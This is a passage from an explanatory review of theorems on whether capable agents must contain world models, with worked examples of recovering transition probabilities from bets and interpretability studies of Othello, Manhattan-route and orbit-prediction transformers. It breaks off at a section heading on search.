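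With δ = 0.2, the condition forces the robot to put more than half its probability on the better side whenever that side's chance is above 0.625. For ten pushes that each succeed with probability 0.3, the robot must favour "more" at *k* = 1, where its chance is 0.85, and "at most" at *k* = 3, where its chance is 0.65. At *k* = 2 the better side has a chance of only 0.62, so the robot may favour either. The outsider therefore sees the robot's preference change at 2 or 3, and estimates the probability of success at 0.2 or 0.3. Unless the robot reports its probabilities, the outsider has to ask each question many times to learn which side it prefers.

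With *N* attempts and a natural logarithm, Cifuentes's bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/*N*) + 2L/(3*N*) + 1/*N*, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For a fixed failure rate, the error still shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. But L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. With P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, which means goals of depth 101, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Agent never randomises | Agent may randomise |
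| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | no bound |

At δ = 0.5, the agent can meet the standard with choices that carry no information about P. If it tosses a fair coin to choose a side before each bet and then carries out the attempts, it wins half the time whatever P is. The best policy's chance of winning is at most 1, so half is always enough. An agent that never randomises can't do this, because it has to commit to one side, and the wrong side may have almost no chance of winning.

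Cifuentes points out that the limit comes from using bets with only two sides. If a goal offered one alternative for each exact number of successes, from none to ten, no random choice with fixed probabilities could be at least half as good as the best choice for every P. It would need to put about half its probability on "none" for P near 0 and about half on "ten" for P near 1, which leaves almost nothing for "five". He doesn't work out a bound for goals like this.

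### Goals with two alternatives

A bet on "at most three successes in ten" is easy to describe, but expressing it in the theorem's goal language requires listing every possible sequence of successes and failures. Of these, 176 have at most three successes and 848 have more. For 50 attempts, there are about 10^15 sequences in total.

Cifuentes proves that two alternatives are enough. In bets like those in Richens and colleagues' experiment, the robot chooses between *r* successes in a row and *N* failures in a row, and the outsider varies *r*. With P = 0.3 and *N* = 100, a run of 29 successes is more likely than 100 failures and a run of 30 is less likely, so an optimal robot switches to the failures when *r* reaches 30. The ratio log(1 − P)/log P must therefore lie between 0.29 and 0.30, which puts P between about 0.297 and 0.302.

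The error now shrinks on the order of log *N*/*N*, faster than the 1/√*N* of the 2025 bound. His explicit bound for an optimal agent is 2 log(*N* + 1)/*N*. For P = 0.5, this is tighter than the 2025 bound only after about 700 attempts, although the example shows that the actual error can be much smaller.

These bets also work better when the failure rate is high. With the older bets on 100 pushes, a robot with a failure rate of 0.49 could switch anywhere from 28 to 32. With runs, it could switch only at 30 or 31, because each extra success multiplies the chance of the whole run by 0.3, so a wrong choice quickly becomes much worse than the right one. Cifuentes proves the result for failure rates below one half and for agents that never randomise.

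However, the new standard is harder to meet, because a small error in an agent's estimate can make it fail badly on a bet about runs, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment. With the older bets, a robot that believed P was 0.31 instead of 0.3 would switch at 31 instead of 30 and lose very little. Nobody could check the new standard by running trials either, because 100 failures in a row have a chance of about 3 in 10^16, whereas the better side of an older bet always has a chance of at least one half.

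### Good performance on average

An agent that acts perfectly on 95% of goals and fails completely on the rest doesn't meet the 2025 standard, but its average regret is only 0.05. Nayebi's theorems use average regret and apply to agents that may randomise.

His main step is a calculation about a single bet. Suppose one side has a chance of 0.75 and the other 0.25. The *margin* is the distance from one half, here 0.25. An agent that puts probability *w* on the wrong side succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5*w*, so its regret is 0.5*w*/0.75, or two thirds of *w*. Wrong bets cost more when the margin is larger. For every bet with a margin of at least γ,

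regret ≥ *w* × *c*(γ), where *c*(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

The average of *w* over all the bets in an evaluation, counting *w* as zero where the margin is below γ, can't exceed the average regret divided by *c*(γ). With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, this average probability of a wrong choice is at most 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075.

This figure is an average over all the bets, including nearly even ones, which count as zero. If only a quarter of the bets have a margin of 0.25 or more, the agent could put a probability of 0.3 on the wrong side of those bets. Nayebi also requires the evaluation to include confident bets in both directions. Otherwise an agent that always answered "yes" might do well without knowing anything, like the regulator that always presses the reset button.

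When the agent sees the full state, the same step recovers approximate transition probabilities. For one transition, the outsider asks about every *k* from 0 to *N* and adds up the probabilities that the agent gives to "more than *k*". An optimal agent chooses "more" for every *k* below the median number of successes, so the sum is the median. For an imperfect agent, the error averaged over all transitions is at most

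√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √*N* + (average regret)/*c*(γ)

plus a term of order 1/*N*. With γ = 0.25, an average regret of 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, the two main terms come to 0.017 + 0.075 = 0.092. More attempts reduce only the first. Choosing a larger γ brings the second closer to 0.05, but never below it.

An average error of 0.05 may be no better than an uninformed guess. The probabilities of all the possible next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 20 states the average transition probability is 0.05. Guessing zero for every transition would therefore give an average error of exactly 0.05. The guarantee is informative only if the agent's regret is small compared with one over the number of states.

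An outsider can recover what an agent's actions would do but, even if the agent performs perfectly, cannot in general recover what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. Nayebi shows this with an example of the following form. A lamp has two buttons, and a hidden coin toss decides what each press does. In one environment, either button lights the lamp on heads. In another, the left button lights it on heads and the right button on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both environments, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights, pressing the right button instead would also have lit it in the first environment but not in the second.

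### Most tasks and some actions

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, relax the worst-case standard in another way. They draw a task at random and require only that the agent's regret exceeds some limit ζ with a probability of at most δ. (They measure regret as the difference between the best chance of success and the agent's.)

The theorem covers only *affordances*, the combinations of state and action in which the action is likely to have its intended result. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose hand is next to the block, but not for one across the room. The theorem guarantees that an outsider can estimate the transition probabilities for afforded actions from the policy of an agent that doesn't randomise. The agent might also know what other actions would do, but its performance doesn't guarantee that it does.

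The outsider has to allow for some wrong answers. Suppose the robot at the sticky door chooses "more" for *k* = 0, 1 and 2 and "at most" from 3 upwards, except for a stray "more" at 7. The outsider picks the switch point that contradicts the fewest answers, which is still 3. With 100 attempts, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the probability that the estimate is wrong by more than about 0.105 is at most 0.03. With δ = 0.3, the upper bound on this probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

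The proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that plans with a model. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent believes it is 0.55, with 100 attempts it answers wrongly for every *k* from 50 to 54. These mistakes all move the switch in the same direction, and choosing the best-fitting switch doesn't remove them.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tested partial models in a simulation of a robot arm moving blocks. They used a language model to predict the results of actions, and searched for a plan using either all actions or only those the language model classified as possible. With three blocks and four runs of each method, the restricted search found a rewarding arrangement after 2.75 simulations on average, while the full search never found one within its limit of four simulations. A planner can therefore benefit from a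 partial model. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers gave the planner its model instead of recovering one from a capable agent.

### States the agent cannot see

Cifuentes proves that his bound for random policies also holds when the agent can't see the full state. Suppose the robot's sensors fail, so that it can't tell the corridor from the room, but its goals still refer to where it really is. It makes its bet with its first action and then chooses between "push" and "back" at random for ever. It will eventually push the door from the corridor ten times, and each of those pushes succeeds with probability 0.3, so the odds are the same as for a robot that can see. The robot never knows where it is or whether it has won, but if it bets well, its bets still reveal P.

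Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. Part of his explanation is that only the first action requires knowledge, and after that the robot moves at random. It also helps that the robot has unlimited time. If there were twenty doors in a row that each opened on the first push, and "back" returned the robot to the start from anywhere, a robot choosing at random would need about two million moves on average to pass them all. If the goals rewarded speed, random movement would no longer be the best policy, and Cifuentes thinks the result might then be false.

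A blind robot also seems unable to learn P on its own, because its observations are the same whether a door opens three times in ten or eight times in ten. It could learn the odds from a trainer who sees its true position and scores its bets, or its designer could build them in. Without such help, it could meet the standard only by luck. The theorem therefore applies to agents that bet well, but in some environments there may be no way for an agent to become one.

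If the goals instead refer only to what the agent observes, the blind robot's best policy doesn't depend on P, because all its observations are the same. An outsider therefore can't recover P. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an outsider could recover from such goals when the agent sees only part of the state.

### Bets on future observations

Nayebi studies agents whose tasks concern observations. In his set-up, a *test* consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a list of the observation sequences that count as "yes". The agent bets on "yes" or "no" at even odds, the actions are then carried out, and the agent wins if it was right. The relevant prediction is the probability of "yes" given the agent's history.

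Optimal even-odds bets don't determine these predictions. In his example, the agent first sees a signal that reveals nothing. Then, whatever it does, it sees either endless 0s or endless 1s, with 0s more likely. For any test, the best bet is "yes" if endless 0s count as "yes", and "no" otherwise. This holds whether the probability of 0s is 0.6 or 0.9, so an optimal agent makes the same bets in both environments.

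At the sticky door, the robot could push repeatedly, and changing *k* had the same effect as changing the odds. Here chance settles the hidden fact once, so there are no repeated outcomes to count. The outsider has to vary the odds directly, as with the ticket prices in the example of Wentworth's repaired theorem. The agent chooses between betting on "yes" and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten tickets, with chances of 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. If the probability of 0s is 0.6, an optimal agent prefers the bet on 0s to six of the tickets. If it is 0.9, the agent prefers the bet to nine. The proportion of tickets that the agent turns down is the outsider's estimate of the probability.

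With *K* tickets, the average squared error of the estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). An agent with no regret and ten tickets gives estimates within 0.05 of the truth. If its average regret is 0.01, the root-mean-square error could be as high as 0.15, and more tickets would hardly lower that limit. Average regret therefore has to be very low to guarantee precise estimates.

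Nayebi's negative result doesn't conflict with Cifuentes's positive one, because they consider agents that succeed at different things:

| What the agent does well | What an outsider can recover |
| --- | --- |
| Bets on repeated attempts, judged by the hidden state | The hidden transition probabilities |
| Bets on future observations, at even odds | Whether each event is more likely than not |
| Bets on future observations, at many odds | The probability of each event, but not the hidden process that produces it |

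An agent that succeeds in the sense of the first row must already have information about hidden states that its observations may never provide. In the other rows, if two hidden processes lead to the same observations after any sequence of actions, they require the same bets, so no choice of odds would distinguish them.

Nayebi recovers more than separate predictions in a special case. If a finite set of predictions determines all the others, and each new observation changes them by a linear rule, an outsider can also estimate the rule. This requires questioning the agent after several suitably different histories. He suggests that these conditions may hold for agents doing limited tasks that people can reset.

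### Histories that the memory must separate

An agent's predictions depend on its history, so good bets require some memory. In the earlier task, an agent must find out on each run which of two buttons raises a number. Suppose each press has its usual effect nine times in ten. In one run the agent has found that the left button raises the number, and in another that the left button lowers it. The display shows 5 in both runs.

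The agent now bets on whether pressing the left button will raise the number. The chance is 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the other. If its memory is in the same state in both runs, it must bet or randomise the same way in both. Its average success is then 0.5, however it bets, whereas an agent that remembered would achieve 0.9. The forgetful agent's average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44.

Nayebi turns this into a general bound. For a pair of histories and a test drawn at random from the evaluation, let *m* be the probability that the two histories require opposite bets on the test, each with a margin of at least γ, and that the agent's memory does not distinguish the histories. The agent's average regret is then at least *m* × *c*(γ)/2. If γ is 0.4 and the average regret is 0.05, *m* is at most 0.11.

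Nayebi's bound requires less of an agent's memory than Wentworth's theorem on stored summaries does. The memory has to distinguish only histories that call for opposite confident bets. It could merge a history after which the number has a 0.6 probability of rising with one after which the probability is 0.9, because the best even-odds bet is the same. Both results assume that the agent can't look back at the history when it decides.

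### Modular memory and agreement between agents

An evaluation may contain several kinds of test, such as bets about buttons and about doors. Nayebi applies his memory theorem to each kind separately. If a kind makes up a share *p* of the tests, the proportion of wrongly merged cases within it is at most 2/(*p* × *c*(γ)) times the average regret. As the average regret approaches zero, the memory must therefore preserve the distinctions needed for every kind of test, as long as the evaluation includes suitable pairs of histories for each.

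He calls this "informational modularity", but it doesn't imply separate modules. A single stored number from 1 to 4 could record both which button raises the display and whether a door is locked. The result is also weak for rare tasks. If the average regret is 0.05, the margin is 0.4 and one test in a hundred concerns doors, the formula gives a limit of more than 11 for a proportion that can't exceed 1, so the agent could forget everything about doors.

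By the same reasoning, if the same test needs opposite confident bets as conditions change, the agent's memory must track which conditions apply. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that an agent with them feels anything.

His corollary on agreement concerns two agents facing the same evaluation, and it has three conditions:

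- The average regret of both agents approaches zero.
- Neither memory distinguishes two histories if every test calls for the same response after both, where the response is a confident "yes", a confident "no" or neither.
- Whenever the responses to two histories differ, at least one test in the evaluation calls for opposite confident bets after them.

The two agents' memories are then the same apart from their labels. For example, one agent might store 1 and 2 where the other stores "left" and "right". The result applies only to the histories in the evaluation.

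Nayebi suggests that this could help explain why different neural networks trained on increasingly general tasks, and even networks and brains, seem to develop similar representations. The second condition makes this uncertain, because the explanation works only to the extent that training or evolution removes unnecessary information. An agent that stored its whole history would also bet perfectly, but nobody could reconstruct its memory from that of an agent that stored only "left" or "right". The third condition is also restrictive, because it excludes evaluations in which one history makes an event 90% likely and another makes it 50% likely, unless some other test separates the two histories with opposite bets.

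### What one task reveals

All these results involve many goals or bets. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves the figure given earlier for an agent with only one reward. With *n* states and *m* actions, the agent's optimal policy conveys exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits to an outsider who initially knows nothing about the environment.

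In the two-state room with a reward for warmth, the outsider learns two bits about the environment from the optimal policy. If that policy is to turn the heater on in both states, the outsider learns that the heater makes warmth more likely in a cold room and in a warm one. Each fact rules out half of the possible environments, leaving a quarter. The outsider's best guess for the chance that the heater warms a cold room rises only from 0.5 to 0.67, while the true figure is 0.8. Watching the agent pursue a reward for cold as well would add nothing, because the opposite action would be best in each state.

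The general proof compares any two policies, starting from an environment in which the first is optimal. In every state where the two policies choose different actions, the proof swaps the effects of those actions. The second policy now leads to the same results as the first did, so it is optimal in the new environment. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Ties between policies occur only in a set of zero volume. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*ⁿ policies that choose one action per state. Learning which one is optimal therefore reduces the volume of possible environments by a factor of *m*ⁿ, which is *n* log₂ *m* bits of information.

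The result holds whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its long-run average reward, or a sum in which later rewards count for less. If there is only one step, the result also requires that the agent have some chance of starting in each state. It does not cover goals that specify a sequence of states and actions, like those in the 2025 theorem.

Harwood and colleagues describe the figure as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs. The bound depends on the outsider's initial beliefs. They prove that the figure is the same for any initial beliefs that don't change when we relabel the actions, but an outsider who already knew that heaters always make warmth more likely would learn nothing from the policy in the room. Their appendix shows that *n* log₂ *m* is the most that a policy can reveal on average, whatever the initial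 beliefs. It is also the number of bits needed to write the policy as a table with one action per state, so for an outsider who begins in complete ignorance, the whole table is information about the environment.

The agent must also see the full state, act without memory or randomness, and be exactly optimal. A slightly suboptimal agent could choose either of two almost equally good actions, so we would expect its policy to contain less information. Harwood and colleagues leave open how quickly the information falls as the agent gets worse.

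## Whether a model recovered from behaviour is inside the system

By Harwood and colleagues' measure, a list of the best action in each state can consist entirely of information about the environment. But the list doesn't predict anything, and an agent can follow it without predicting anything. The recovery theorems have the same limitation, since an agent need not represent or use the model that an outsider computes from its choices.

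### A table that meets the premises

Suppose a machine chooses the robot's actions at the sticky door by looking them up in a table that lists the best action after every history, for every goal up to some depth. The machine satisfies the premises of the 2025 theorem, because Richens and colleagues define an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions. As with the table of bets in the two-state room, a probability can be recovered from the machine's choices even though the machine never uses it. A table with a row for each narrow range of mixtures would do the same for the 2024 theorem. Nobody could build tables of this size, but neither theorem limits the size of the agent.

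Richens and colleagues leave open how an agent uses the model and make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what it knows. They do claim that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, which answers part of the objection. They contrast their result with older theorems that let an observer attribute beliefs and preferences to an agent. An observer can do this even for an agent that acts at random, and learns nothing about the environment by doing so, whereas their procedure recovers the environment's true transition probabilities.

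The table's entries must come either from an author who knew the odds of opening the door or from a training process that extracted those odds from experience, so the theorem still limits what anyone can train from given data. But informational equivalence is a weak relation. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a complete list of best moves adds no information to the rules, yet a beginner who knows the rules plays badly. Similarly, the table holds the odds only in the sense that someone who queries it enough times can calculate them.

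Richens and colleagues suggest that implicit world models could explain why AI systems acquire abilities nobody trained them for, since a model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. A planner could use its model this way, but the table has no row for a goal deeper than those its author covered. An outsider would have to extract the model and plan with it, as Letcher and colleagues did. The explanation therefore works only if the system itself uses the model, which the theorem doesn't establish.

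Richens and colleagues also infer that a capable network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations for all possible questions taken together. But while the machine answers a single bet, the only active entry is "more" or "at most", which shows only whether the chance of opening the door is above some threshold.

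### Bets on the quantity to be recovered

Another objection is that each test goal in the proof amounts to a question about a transition probability, since the agent bets on how often an action will lead to a particular state. It isn't surprising that an agent that answers such questions well reveals the probability. An agent that is good at cleaning kitchens or delivering parcels might never face such a question.

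The proof needs only a small set of goals, but those goals are the bets, so the objection still stands. Richens and colleagues think that other sets of goals, and other kinds of task, would probably also be enough. The evidence for this is thin so far, because the goals in their experiment and the goals with two alternatives in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* are still bets on how often a transition occurs.

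Their example of the maintenance robot is a better argument. Suppose a repair takes ten steps that each succeed with probability *p*, and the robot can look for an engineer instead. If its chance of finding one is 0.5, it should attempt the repair only if *p*¹⁰ is more than 0.5, or *p* is more than 0.933. If the chance is 0.3, the threshold for *p* falls to 0.887. So if an optimal robot looks for the engineer in the first case and attempts the repair in the second, *p* must be between 0.887 and 0.933. Ordinary choices between risky plans can therefore reveal transition probabilities, but only if the plans sometimes have similar chances of success. A robot that could always find an engineer could be very reliable, but its choices would reveal almost nothing about its repairs.

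The procedure in the 2025 experiment still worked on agents that failed completely on some goals, but those agents planned with a built-in model, and the experimenters again tested them with bets. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the outsider would learn from an agent whose competence was in tasks other than betting.

### Choices or activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, look for world models in a network's activations. They usually train a *probe*, a small predictor, to read some fact about the world from the activations. They may then edit the activations and see whether the network behaves as if the fact had changed.

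Richens and colleagues see several advantages in recovering a model from an agent's choices rather than by probing its network. The method works when a company keeps the network's parameters private, and one procedure covers every agent that meets the standard, whereas a probe may need retraining when the network changes. It also recovers how the environment changes, while a probe typically recovers only the environment's present state. Finally, researchers train probes on labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the model was in the network, in the probe or in the two together. This last advantage is limited, because the outsider in the 2025 theorem must also supply the list of states that the goals refer to.

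Their most serious objection is that using editing experiments to establish that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". To count as having a model, the agent must respond consistently to edits. In their view, this amounts to assuming low regret under interventions, and by the 2024 theorem an agent with that property already has a causal model.

The charge is fair against anyone who assumes the consistency, but not against an experimenter who makes the edit and records the result, because the edit can fail. The 2024 theorem also concerns changes to the environment that the agent knows about, whereas an edit changes the network, not the environment. Edits can also distinguish systems that questioning cannot, such as the planner and the table that made identical bets. A more practical danger is that researchers may try many edits and report the one that worked, so the experiments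 need controls such as random edits of the same size.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which a network can have a world model. In the weak sense, researchers can decode the state of the world from the network's activations. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, be used by the network, and support generalisation to new situations. By this account, the evidence that language models have world models mostly supports the weak sense. The theorems don't establish a world model in either sense, because recovering transition probabilities from a policy doesn't require the activations at any moment to reveal the state.

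### Othello

The best-known evidence from trained networks began with the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next move from written records of games, which contained only moves and no picture of the board. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts, probes could recover the state of the board from the activations. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe would read one square differently, without changing the record of moves. The network's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. Later work showed that even linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, succeed if they classify each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

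So this network used something like a board to choose its moves. A record of the current board predicts nothing by itself, but to keep it up to date the network must somehow compute how each move changes the board. It need not use a single rule for this, and another analysis of a network trained on Othello concluded that the network relied on many separate heuristics.

Researchers now often combine decoding with editing. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks that learned several variants of the game at once. Edits based on a probe for the classic rules steered a network's predictions under other rules almost as well as edits based on a probe for those other rules, even where the two probes were only moderately similar. Comparing the probes alone would have underestimated how much of the board representation the variants share. However, the experimenters edited all eight layers at once,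 and they note that this may interfere with more than the representation they meant to change.

In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), interacting agents generate the sequences, and the network's activations come to represent what each agent believes. The researchers call this evidence only correlational, so they also replaced the represented beliefs with those from a different sequence. When they mixed in only part of the replacement, the network's predictions were intermediate, which would be hard to explain if the beliefs could be decoded from the activations but the network did not use them.

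### Tests of coherence

A network can predict legal moves without any model of the game. If two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, a program with no information about the board can pick a column at random and be legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for tests that go beyond the next move.

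Their tests apply to worlds with finitely many states and no randomness. In the *compression* test, two different sequences lead to the same state, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, two sequences lead to different states. If a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should accept it after that sequence and reject it after the other.

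They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and the turns. One set of journeys followed the shortest route, another followed routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third wandered at random. In the hardest test, the researchers also replaced some of the network's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely:

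| Training journeys | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid journeys when half the turns are detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Nearly shortest routes | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 93% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from journeys generated by the network trained on random walks, it contained streets running in impossible directions. Adding random errors at the same rate to journeys from the true map distorted the reconstruction much less. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

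They also retested the two Othello networks from 2022, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both predicted legal moves well and gave similar probe results. But the championship network failed the compression and distinction tests and produced illegal games as soon as the researchers forced detours, while the synthetic one passed almost perfectly. Good players avoid most legal moves, just as efficient drivers avoid most streets, so records of their games contain less information about the rules.

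Large language models of the time did poorly on the same tests when given seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle with three people but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often gave different answers about what could follow two sets of statements that allowed the same seating arrangements.

### Inside the taxi network

A failure in these tests can have several causes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify each one from a pattern of activity in one layer at least 90% of the time.

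To test whether the network used these patterns, the researchers chose scenes in which the taxi was one turn from its destination. They replaced the pattern for its actual position with the one for a different intersection, from which a different turn would lead to the destination. In 93.0% of 200 scenes, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8.0% of scenes when the researchers used patterns for randomly chosen intersections. They had used the same 200 scenes to select the strength of the edit, which could have inflated the result. But across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections tested.

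The network also had information about streets, which is closer to a world model in the theorems' sense. When the researchers added an intersection's pattern and then fed in a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. A probe correctly identified the next intersection for 89.2% of turns from intersections it had not been trained on.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the network tracks the taxi. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the network can confuse it with another. This happens mostly on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. In the compression test, the activations showed the correct shared intersection for both routes in all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, including 94 that failed the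 test. Strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 out of 1 and the share of successful journeys with detours from 63% to 72%, so it removed only some of the failures.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion from behaviour was therefore too pessimistic for this network, but it was right for the networks trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. Yet the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. It was excellent at a practical task despite having a poor map, which is the best evidence for the second objection to the theorem. This result isn't a counterexample, because the theorem requires success at every goal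 up to some depth. A network that collapses when someone forces it to take a detour would fail goals such as reaching the destination by a particular street.

Training can also encourage a better map. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a network trained to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state reaches a compression score of 0.71. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks, this method raised the score only from 0.52 to 0.56 but raised the share of correctly recovered streets from 82% to 95%.

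### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested whether a network has a model in the strong sense by examining what it learns from a few new examples (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They used this test instead of probing because several different descriptions of the world may be decodable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the network uses.

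Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. A comparison model that received the planets' masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

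This result limits what we should conclude from the word "model" in the theorems. The network predicts how its environment evolves with a tiny error, which is all the theorems' definition of a model would require in a world without actions. But it may not have a single compact law that it can apply to a new question. It may still use something like the planets' masses and velocities to predict their positions, even though it failed to learn the force from a small number of examples.

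Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave every board a random label, trained the network on a few labelled games, and checked whether it then gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70, no better than one without previous training. Its score for telling different boards apart was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network. The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which means they extrapolated from what had mattered for predicting moves.

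Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns, but the network still distinguishes them. The grouping makes the network more robust, because when it mistakes one intersection for a similar one, the turn it chooses is usually legal. So grouping by legal moves doesn't show that a network lacks a map, but it may explain why a network with a map learns new tasks from the wrong features.

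### Strong agents with weak models

Some agents have a component that their designers call a world model, and even this need not be accurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five such agents, each of which learns to predict the game and improves its policy on predicted games while collecting new experience in the real one. The researchers then froze each finished model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. Scores run from −21 to 21:

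| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the frozen models the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. In the same comparison across 26 Atari games, four of the agents each scored lower in at least 22 games. The researchers trained each agent only once, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent.

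They suggest that such a model mainly supplies extra practice close to what the agent is already doing, and that new experience keeps correcting the model. Freezing the models partway through training gave mixed support for this: two of the agents clearly got worse and one didn't. None of these agents contradicts the theorem, because each learned a single game with a single objective. But they do show that calling part of an agent a model doesn't establish that the agent has an accurate one.

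A world model can also be outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how an agent can keep a map, a file of notes or a simulation program and consult it. The world model then belongs to the whole system, and people can inspect it directly. An outsider who sees only the system's choices can't tell whether they came from the network's parameters or from the external model.

### A citation of the theorem

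Engineering papers have begun to use the theorem as a premise. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team presents language models that predict what a terminal, a website or a phone will show after an agent acts. The team cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent that generalises across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model, and so describes such models "not merely as useful but as necessary" for general-purpose agents.

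This is close to Richens and colleagues' own summary, but it omits the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and can always get from any state to any other. A terminal shows only a small part of a computer's state, and the Qwen team mentions operations that no one can undo. The theorem also concerns information in the policy, while the team's world model is a network that generates predictions. The theorem would apply to a good enough agent trained only to choose actions, so it can't show that agents need separate training in prediction. The team's experiments are better evidence for such training, which it reports improved agents' results on seven benchmarks.

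They also cite Richens and colleagues for the claim that an agent that can predict the consequences of its actions can, in principle, do no worse than one that can't. But the theorem shows that competent agents have a model, not that having a model lets an agent do at least as well. The claim is plausible for an ideal agent, which could ignore any prediction that didn't help, but real agents may not know when to do so. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents that had to consult a world model as a tool generally performed worse than agents that could choose whether to.

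## Whether capable systems must search

A world model predicts what actions will do, but something else has to use those predictions to choose an action. The planning thermostat does this by search, which means it generates candidate actions, evaluates the predicted result of each, and chooses among them based on those evaluations. No known theorem shows that a capable system must search. However, researchers have found planning inside a few trained networks, most clearly in one that solves box-pushing puzzles, so something close to search can develop without anyone building it in.

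### How search differs from a learned rule

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser in this sense because it doesn't compare ways of doing so, although its designer did.

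A learned rule goes straight from a situation to an action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that proposes a chess move instantly, unlike a program that explores a tree of possible moves and replies. But a network that answers instantly may still be searching, because one pass through a large network involves many layers of calculation, and some of them could be used to compare a few moves.

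Experimenters therefore look for other signs of search. If a network builds its plan step by step, extra computation before it acts should improve the plan. If it works out its route, editing its activations to mark the preferred route as unavailable should lead it to find another. A network that had only memorised the first route could not do this.

### Why the theorems stop short of search

The theorems described so far are about world models and memory, and none of them shows that an agent searches. Most of them couldn't, because their premises concern only the agent's policy, and a lookup table can implement any policy without searching. A theorem about search would need a further premise, such as a limit on the system's size or running time, or an assumption about how training produced it. Altair's conjecture, which nobody has proved, includes a size limit.

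Nayebi points out that the classical results on control are constructive. They show that an optimal controller can work from beliefs or a world model, but not that it must. Likewise, results showing that search can find the best policy don't show that search is necessary.

### Why training might favour search

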